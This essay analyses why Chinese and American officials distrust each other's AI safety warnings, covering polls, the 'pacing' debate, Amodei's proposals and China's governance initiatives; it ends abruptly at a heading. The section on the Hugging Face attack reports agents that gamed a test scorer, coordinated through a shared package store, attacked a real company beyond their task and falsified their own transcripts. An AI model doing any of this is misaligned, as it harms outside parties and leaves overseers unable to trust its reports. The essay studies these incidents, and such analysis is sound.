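In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 per cent said they did, the highest share of any country surveyed, while in the United States 39 per cent did. An Edelman poll in late 2025 found that 87 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans.

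The gap is too large to be chance sampling error, but part of it may not reflect different opinions about AI. Ipsos interviews people online and warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. More importantly, both questions are about AI in general, and someone can enjoy a translation app and still fear that a later system will escape control. To compare beliefs about the shared danger, a pollster would have to ask people in both countries how likely they think a specific catastrophe is by a specific date.

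Surveys of experts cover catastrophe but seldom report results separately for the two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 per cent of whom saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but that figure combines respondents from all countries. A 2016 survey did find a difference. Researchers who had taken their first degree in China gave a median of 28 years until machines could outperform people at every task, while those who had studied in the United States gave 76. That survey is far too old to describe current opinion, but it counts against the idea that Chinese researchers have always thought advanced AI more remote than Americans have.

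Differences in vocabulary also make the two countries' views harder to compare. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of rogue machines, censorship or hackers. Thorbecke cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use other terms for it. According to the White House, the two sides agreed at the September summit to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, which researchers reserve for something that does not yet exist.

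### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 both countries saw the same striking evidence. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight.

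METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. They turned the store into a message board by creating folders in it. About 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

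Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and could have submitted it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, a check OpenAI had not included. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. From 11 July about 700 agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They also learned to disguise some commands in their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind.

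METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential material, though METR says that any omission important to its conclusions is noted. The basic facts seem secure, but it is less clear what they imply about a larger disaster, because the agents were trying to get a pass mark and showed no interest in power for its own sake. A worried reader will answer that even this trivial goal led them to break out of their test, organise themselves and attack a real company.

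On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. In China the first public reaction was mostly about the role of a Chinese model. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Zhipu. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported fears that American safeguards would drive customers to Chinese rivals. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who concluded that countries can deal with global risks through cooperation but not through technology barriers.

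TC260 came closer to Cotra's reading. Its September framework mentions models that exploited loopholes to raise their test scores, broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems. It names no company, but the description fits the accident. While the accident led some Americans to ask for a slower pace, it gave Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, a reason for a faster one. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter this type of risk at all, and suggested that developers might have to speed up to "also feel the risks".

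Even when two people read an incident in the same way, their estimates may not converge. Suppose one puts the chance of a serious loss of control at 5 per cent and the other at 50 per cent, and both think an attack like this one is four times as likely if the danger is real. By the updating rule, the first should move to about 17 per cent and the second to 80, which widens the gap between them from 45 points to 63. A second incident of equal weight would narrow it to 48 points, and a third to about 21. A doubter who blames the attack on careless engineering at OpenAI will hardly count it as evidence about AI in general, and the gap will grow faster.

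An incident in a Chinese laboratory would be harder for Chinese officials to dismiss. A small one may already have happened. Thorbecke writes that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment during a cybersecurity trial. But Frontier Security, the firm that reported this, is American, so a distrustful reader in Beijing has a reason to discount it.

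### Two common claims

Foreign observers often say that Chinese leaders see AI mainly as an economic tool, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Despite its warnings, TC260's framework calls innovation and development the first priority. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the AI race as a decade-long contest that is ultimately about whose industries profit most from the technology. Schaefer also mentions Beijing's willingness to slow the release of models. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

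But the claim leaves out political control. Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. Between 2020 and 2022, it imposed heavy penalties on its own technology companies and strict rules on their algorithms. After ChatGPT showed how far behind China was, Beijing softened its draft rules on generative AI. Leaders who cared only about economic output would not have accepted the costs of the earlier crackdown. China's leaders seem to regard AI as an economic tool that the Party must be able to govern. It is much less certain how far they also fear AI itself, although state media did refer to "loss of control" after a study session of the top leadership in early 2026 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #25*).

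The other claim is that opinion differs as much within each country as between them. The Ipsos figures allow a rough test of this for the two publics. If 39 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Chinese people think AI products do more good than harm, two randomly chosen Americans would give different answers about 48 per cent of the time, two Chinese people about 28 per cent, and an American and a Chinese person about 57 per cent. By this measure, the claim is nearly true of Americans but false of Chinese people.

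The claim holds better among leaders and experts. The Anthropic researcher who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is surely further from Trump than Trump is from the Chinese think tank that ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Yao and Bengio signed the same statement in London, and Xiao says that many Chinese and American experts in unofficial talks share similar concerns. But these experts chose to attend meetings about AI risk, so their agreement doesn't show what the average researcher in either country thinks. Disagreement among Chinese officials is also harder to see, because they rarely contradict Xi in public, whereas an American senator loses little by contradicting Trump.

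## Why do Chinese officials and commentators suspect American AI warnings?

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of American AI companies said publicly that safety might require slowing AI down. The employees did so in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but Chinese officials did not reply to them. Beijing reacted only in September, after Dario Amodei combined a similar warning with proposals to hold China back.

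### What Amodei asked for

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown how a badly trained swarm might behave. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Slower progress might give researchers an extra year or two to make AI safer. He thought the same proposal had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers.

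Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with much the same access as employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognizing how hard compliance would be to verify. Companies would keep training models throughout, and he expected progress to still "seem fast".

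He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and that American companies could slow down only as far as their own lead allowed. He therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and the copying of American models. He believed that doing all this well would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026).

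### Two replies from Beijing

The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid run by the Chinese state, answered first, in an editorial on 13 September. Its writers called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was to curb Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026) reports. Yet they also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Rather than deny the danger, they used it to argue for including China.

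The next day, a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the essay. Guo said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI together, and that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interests. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) gives his fuller wording, in which he takes no position on pacing. The accusation of a ploy came from the newspaper, whose editorials show what the authorities are content to see in print but are weaker evidence of policy than a ministry's own statement. Stan also reports a reply from the commerce ministry, but ABC News and the Global Times link that ministry's remarks to an American accusation of copying made a few days before the essay.

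Zhuang observes that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and only lightly about pacing. The silence in July fits this explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the essay came from the head of a leading company and appeared twelve days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi.

### What the critics argue

One Chinese objection is that Amodei's remedy would keep America ahead. Xiang Ligang, a veteran telecoms commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing needs China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down.

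A simple calculation shows how much depends on those restrictions. In spring 2026, the American government's AI testing centre reportedly put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. If American companies worked at three-quarters speed for two years, they would make 18 months' worth of progress.

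| China's speed over the two years | China's progress | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 24 months | 2 months |
| Three-quarters | 18 months | 8 months |
| Half | 12 months | 14 months |

Xiang was right about the intended effect. Amodei expected the American lead to widen, which by his own reasoning meant that China would have to slow down more than the United States.

*美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴* (2026), a commentary republished by the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares the American proposal for a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the guest of honour was in danger of being murdered. It argues that if a slowdown relied on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, existing American industry standards could become the international rules. China would then have to accept rules written by its competitors or take the blame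 for refusing to make AI safe.

Critics can find better evidence in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months before the essay. The company argued that tighter chip controls and action against copying might allow America and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It supported talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thought their prospects "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". A Chinese reader could fairly take this to mean that the talks should start once China has lost. The paper came out in the week that Trump and Xi were due to meet in Beijing. Liang and Hu (2026) called it "inexplicably ill-timed" in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily.

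Anthropic did give a safety reason for wanting a large lead, arguing that in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports this reasoning. A state that is far enough ahead in the model will pause even if its rival races, but a wider gap makes the rival harder to persuade. If the model is roughly right, chip controls would make Amodei's second step easier and his third step harder.

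Another objection concerns timing. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, says that a leader wants everyone else to slow down once staying ahead becomes difficult. Qi adds that the Stanford AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. A small gap in scores can hide a longer gap in time, however. Geopolitechs cites a difference of 27.7 points on LMArena, a site where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On the scale it uses, which comes from chess ratings, the better model should win

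1 / (1 + 10^(−27.7/400)) ≈ 54 per cent

of these comparisons. On expert-level tasks the difference was 46.3 points, or about 57 per cent. Users may therefore see little difference between two models even if one country reached that standard many months after the other.

According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think America generally seeks negotiations when its technological lead is limited and relies on pressure when the lead is overwhelming. The historical evidence for this is mixed at best. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons when it proposed the Baruch Plan and, in 1967, limits on missile defence. Anthropic also wanted to negotiate from a large lead. China would have reason to worry about the terms whether America negotiates from a small lead or a large one, but these two patterns can't both explain when America seeks talks.

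Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the companies calling for restraint were speeding up their purchases of computing power, their new models and their preparations to sell shares. This is a fair criticism of what they were doing in September. But it will be hard to judge whether a company has kept its word, because Amodei's essay set no speed to measure it against.

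The Huxiu commentary attributes a selfish motive to each supporter of the slowdown. It says Anthropic wants to referee rules it already meets, OpenAI needs relief from its enormous spending, and Elon Musk wants time for his company xAI to catch up. Any of these may be true, but a commentator can always find such a motive, because a freeze helps whoever is ahead and a pause lets the others catch up. The experts in Qi's article also say that American officials who reject a slowdown are trying to contain China. If calling for restraint and refusing it both count as signs of containment, Beijing can't learn anything about American motives from either. John Foster Dulles reasoned about the Soviet Union in much the same way.

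The chip controls raise the most practical difficulty. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricts China's access to the computing power behind frontier AI. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Chinese executives on how much this matters, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Gorbachev's complaint about milking machines applies with more force here, because America refuses to sell China the technology it most needs.

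### Was Amodei sincere?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, before Anthropic existed. Even the Huxiu commentary accepts that the company has made safety its trademark since its founding in 2021. Amodei therefore could not have invented the danger in 2026 in response to Chinese models catching up.

Anthropic's support for chip controls is also older than the essay. Jack Clark, one of its founders, argued for them in written testimony to a congressional committee (Clark, 2025). In July 2026 the company again called for tighter controls and a longer lead, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes how Chinese commentators had already interpreted the company's accusations of copying as lobbying by then. Amodei told CBS News that he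 has "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026).

This record makes part of the essay uninformative about the danger. Amodei would presumably have asked for chip controls in September whether or not AI had become more dangerous, so under the updating rule that request should not change Beijing's estimate of the danger. His call for American companies to slow down is better evidence, because he had thought it pointless in 2023. He also didn't need it to justify the controls, which Washington already had and which Anthropic had long defended on national security grounds. A Chinese analyst assessing the danger should give most weight to the passages on American restraint, which the Global Times editorial treated as camouflage.

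The gap narrowed in the same period that AI began to speed up its own development, so either could have prompted the essay.

Anthropic did bind itself before asking others to follow, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. These outsiders see the company's secrets and may publish embarrassing findings, as METR did about OpenAI. That risk may not be enough to deter a company that wants to deceive. Dave Karpf, an American critic of the technology industry, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank, while Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to TMTPost's *从Anthropic敲钟，看中国大模型怎么定价？*. Delaying the sale would have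 been a signal that required more sacrifice than admitting evaluators, though it might have done little for safety by itself.

The essay is weakest on its remedy. Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI" suggests that he would not have made the appeal if it had meant giving up that lead.

Amodei's defence is that he fears both a Chinese lead and a loss of control over AI. Someone with both fears could have written this essay, because they would see chip controls as a way to give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a contradiction here, because an AI powerful enough to decide the contest between two countries might not obey the winner. The two fears are compatible if Amodei thinks a careful leader would probably keep control and a hurried one might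 not. But he then has to show that a lead will make America more careful, and Trump's remarks that September gave Beijing little reason to expect that.

Chinese readers may find it harder than Americans do to believe that this combination of beliefs is sincere. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes explaining Amodei's outlook to a Chinese acquaintance at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. Amodei values democracy and expects AI to bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to stay ahead. The acquaintance asked, "It's this straightforward?" and could hardly believe there was nothing else. Zhang thinks that analysts in Beijing try to explain American behaviour by looking at balance sheets and opinion polls, and often miss how sincerely Americans hold these beliefs.

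Beijing could learn more by making a counter-offer. It might propose that both countries limit the pace of AI development under inspection, in return for American chips that inspectors could monitor in Chinese data centres. Amodei would probably refuse, since in November he still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". His refusal would show that he feared a Chinese lead more than he valued that particular agreement, not that he had invented the danger of losing control of AI.

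Chinese experts can check some of the warning without relying on Amodei. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is public, and China's standards committee has cited similar behaviour as a danger. They can also test whether Chinese models are beginning to speed up research. They can't see how fast this is happening inside American companies, and an American evaluator working at Anthropic won't reassure someone who distrusts both the evaluator and the company. The deadline for Amodei's prediction about the internet falls between March and September 2027. If the predicted harm hasn't happened by then, that would weaken the prediction but not refute it, because he said only what a swarm could do.

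The evidence suggests that the American warnings had mixed motives behind them and were probably not a ploy. Beijing had good reason to reject the terms and to doubt Amodei's estimate of the danger where it could not check that estimate, but much weaker reason to think the danger was made up.

### The same suspicion in America

Many Americans suspect Amodei too. They usually accuse him of regulatory capture, which means getting rules written to serve an industry's own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". China's foreign ministry used almost the same word eleven months later. The Axios article *AI leaders beg* reported in December 2026 that Sacks had also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

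The Global Times cited American sceptics, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. These critics show that a person can distrust Amodei without being hostile to the United States. But they add little evidence about his motives, because they and the Chinese commentators mostly reason from the same public fact, that Anthropic would benefit.

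In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed a slowdown, but he is willing to assume the concern is genuine. He agrees that competition could make AI more dangerous. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and public regulators with real powers would resolve that objection. As with Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, when someone profits from a rule, that is a reason to examine closely how the rule is written.

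Other critics fear that the slowdown plan would help China, the opposite of Beijing's fear. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) is one example. In the example above, the plan would help China if chip controls failed and the American lead fell to two months, but it would be a trap for China if the controls worked well enough to raise the lead to fourteen months. Washington has not decided which course to take. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, says American controls could move toward bargaining with China or toward strict enforcement, with something in between most likely.

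Disagreement among Americans also makes a coordinated deception less likely. Trump brushed aside Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. But this opposition made Amodei's proposal less valuable to Beijing, because he could not commit the United States to restraint.

### The range of Chinese opinion

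Chinese experts disagree about pacing more than the first headlines suggested. Zhuang reports conversations in which some influential people in Chinese AI policy expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one response. Most of the wider technical and policy community doubted either Amodei's motives or that a slowdown could work. In the same weeks, the head of the Ministry of State Security, who is unsympathetic to Anthropic, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

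A few Chinese scientists favoured restraint before Amodei did. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. His proposal is close to Amodei's definition of pacing but leaves out the chip controls.

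Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, separates the question of why companies warn about AI from the question of whether the risks are real, which the editorials conflated. Liu told the Global Times that companies have strong short-term reasons to make AI sound mysterious and dangerous, because a company that seems to hold the fate of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure" and therefore more valuable. But Liu said people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

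Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, is more alarmed and more hostile. In a blog post of 13 September that spread widely in China, Liu predicted that within a year AI would probably match or surpass his work on kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for a small minority, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. He wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that readers on Chinese technology sites overwhelmingly supported Liu.

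Liu doesn't think Amodei exaggerates the power of AI, but he distrusts the people who would control it, just as Amodei distrusts the Chinese Communist Party. The two men draw the same conclusion about what their own side should do. Liu explained that he had no choice but to join the arms race, because if he slowed down, other companies would build the same systems and end his career anyway.

In his November essay, Amodei turned the proposal into principles for American law. They included risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. A fixed wait would at least give Ma something to check. Amodei also praised a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. But he thought a general pause was undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then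 build advanced AI first. While others accuse Amodei of spreading panic for profit, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Some senior Chinese advisers were no more receptive after the second essay. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered the American calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He said that China should not restrict development "simply because of one concern or another", and that rules should aim to make AI systems trustworthy. Gao disagreed about how much weight the danger deserves, so proof that Amodei was sincere would probably not have changed his mind.

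## Why do American officials and analysts suspect Chinese calls for AI safety cooperation?

China's government also makes appeals for AI safety, and many Americans trust them about as little as Beijing trusts Amodei's. They mostly question what Beijing hopes to gain from cooperation and whether it would honor an agreement.

### What China has proposed

China's main proposal is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls on countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It says that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, and it favours open-source release. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which fits American chip export controls, and supports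 talks within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), provisionally based in Shanghai, as Geopolitechs reported. The Shanghai conference where Li spoke also released a thirteen-point programme, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most of the points are about spreading AI through data centres, open-source software and help for developing countries. The tenth, on safety, calls for risk testing, emergency plans and shared information about threats. The programme also backs two new UN forums on AI, one for scientists and one for governments.

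Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Venezuela, signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026. The new body operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). It had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a post-Soviet communications body, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The list does not include inspections or the power to stop a dangerous project.

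Americans who attack the idea of a joint slowdown are mostly attacking a proposal by other Americans, since neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 programme mentions a pause, and Xi did not mention one when he opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Full text*, asked for early warning systems and for measures "to forestall loss of control", but objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, came closer to calling for restraint around the start of September. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), it raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

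### A route to American technology

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and wrote the article for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. His main evidence is the two governments' only meeting on AI under Biden, in 2024. Washington sent technical experts to explain the shared risks, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

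Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. He distrusts China but also takes the danger of AI seriously, and he co-wrote the bill that would make American companies submit their models for testing.

The complaints about chips in 2024 are weak evidence that China is insincere, because Beijing would want the chips whether or not it feared AI. The absence of experts is stronger evidence, since a government that wanted to learn about a danger would normally bring someone able to ask questions. But Beijing's attitude may have changed. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese decision makers saw the safety of the most general models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, but pay it more attention now that those models are near the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the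 change is opportunistic.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment accepts part of McGuire's worry, writing that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary, but would end the talks if Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety for chips. Former American officials add that Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses from the same conversations (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

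### Who writes the rules

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a post by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, saying that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. The congressional commission on China keeps a register of Chinese influence in UN agencies, USCC's *PRC Representation in International Organizations* (2026).

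These officials are right that the United States would have less influence in a body where every country has one vote. In 1946 Moscow feared an unfriendly majority at the United Nations and refused to give up its veto. But even a Chinese government that sincerely feared AI would prefer to discuss it among friendly countries, for much the same reason that Bessent wants American standards, so China's choice of venue is weak evidence of whether it is sincere.

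WAICO gives Americans better grounds for suspicion than the United Nations does. Kendra Schaefer, also writing for DigiChina, sees it as a bid to compete with Washington over global rules and to get developing countries to adopt Chinese AI. Its reported functions suit that purpose better than they suit an emergency. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

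China would also give up very little under its own proposals. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered an AI weather-warning system to 30 of them, a small commitment for the goodwill it may bring. Neither the initiative nor the 2025 programme limits how capable a Chinese model may become, but both would count against American chip controls. By the logic of costly signals, these documents are nearly all cheap talk, so they should hardly change Washington's opinion of Beijing's sincerity in either direction.

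### Signing and not complying

McGuire also expects that China would break an AI safety agreement and that nobody could verify compliance. He calls China's arms control record poor and cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of these strategists think Soviet concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

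The closest precedent is the September 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Intrusions by Chinese groups fell, but the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and by late 2018 American officials were saying that China was breaking its promise. China seems to have held back somewhat while relations were tolerable and sanctions were a real threat, and to have stopped doing so once a trade war had begun. China's record on nuclear testing is also mixed. It signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996 and has announced no test since, but American officials have accused it of testing in secret.

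China's domestic rules are more encouraging. Sheehan calls them the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models. Companies must pass a government safety and content review before they release a model, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, though the rules don't cover changes users make afterwards. The early rules mainly governed the content AI could produce online, and Lu calls the requirements for the underlying models modest.

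These rules show that Beijing can make its companies obey when the Communist Party's own interests are at stake. Whether it would enforce an agreement with Washington depends on how much the Party thinks runaway AI threatens it too. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Party should see a threat, because an AI that caused chaos across the country could endanger its rule. The center suspects that Beijing worries more about an American lab moving too fast than about China's own companies.

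### Would a slowdown help China?

On 8 September 2026, Bessent said of AI development, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In June, he had said that America's "biggest risk" was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

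Bessent's reasoning is sound if he is right about China. Suppose Washington values a joint pause at 10, racing while China pauses at 8, a race between the two at 4, and pausing while China races at 0. It should then pause only if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to pause too. But if inspectors could catch a Chinese breach early enough to raise the value of pausing while China races from 0 to 3, Washington should pause if the chance of China pausing is just over one in three. Bessent may well be right, given Gao Wen's remark that development is paramount, but he was predicting China's answer to an offer that Washington could have made. By 16 September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. In November he said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according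 to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Some critics fear that China would catch up even if it kept to an agreement, but that depends on what the agreement limits. McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead. If both instead promised not to go beyond the best existing model, China could catch up in eight months. Americans who want to keep their lead therefore have reason to prefer a slowdown to a cap on capability, and China has reason to prefer the cap.

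Leavy adds that inspections and release tests would handicap American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers abroad already build on Chinese models, and they downloaded one family, Qwen, three billion times in six months. This objection holds only if the rules bind Americans alone. That is already partly the case, because the Trump administration's release framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, as the Center for American Progress points out.

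### Maximum pressure

McGuire recommends talking to China only about safety while putting "maximum pressure" on its access to American technology. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls, he thinks the American lead could grow from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four months. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply with them because superior American models could detect cheating. He opposes both loosening the controls in the hope of good faith and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

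Little in the nuclear record supports this plan. Moscow signed the hotline agreement and the test ban in 1963, when it was far behind, but McGuire himself attributes this to the missile crisis. It accepted limits on long-range missiles only in 1972, after it had roughly caught up in numbers. China was far behind both superpowers for decades and, as McGuire complains, refused substantive limits throughout. Its weakness seems to have made it want more weapons rather than a treaty. McGuire could answer that chip controls can hold a country back as nothing did in the nuclear case. But the controls would also give Beijing more reason to think that Americans talk about safety in order to stay ahead.

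Sheehan wants something less ambitious, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own sake, and the two would compare methods. Sheehan doesn't think this requires trust. Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously" may be lying, but asking them technical questions will soon show whether they have thought about it. This would help Washington find out what Beijing understands, though a government can understand a risk well and still decide to accept it.

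### The distillation dispute

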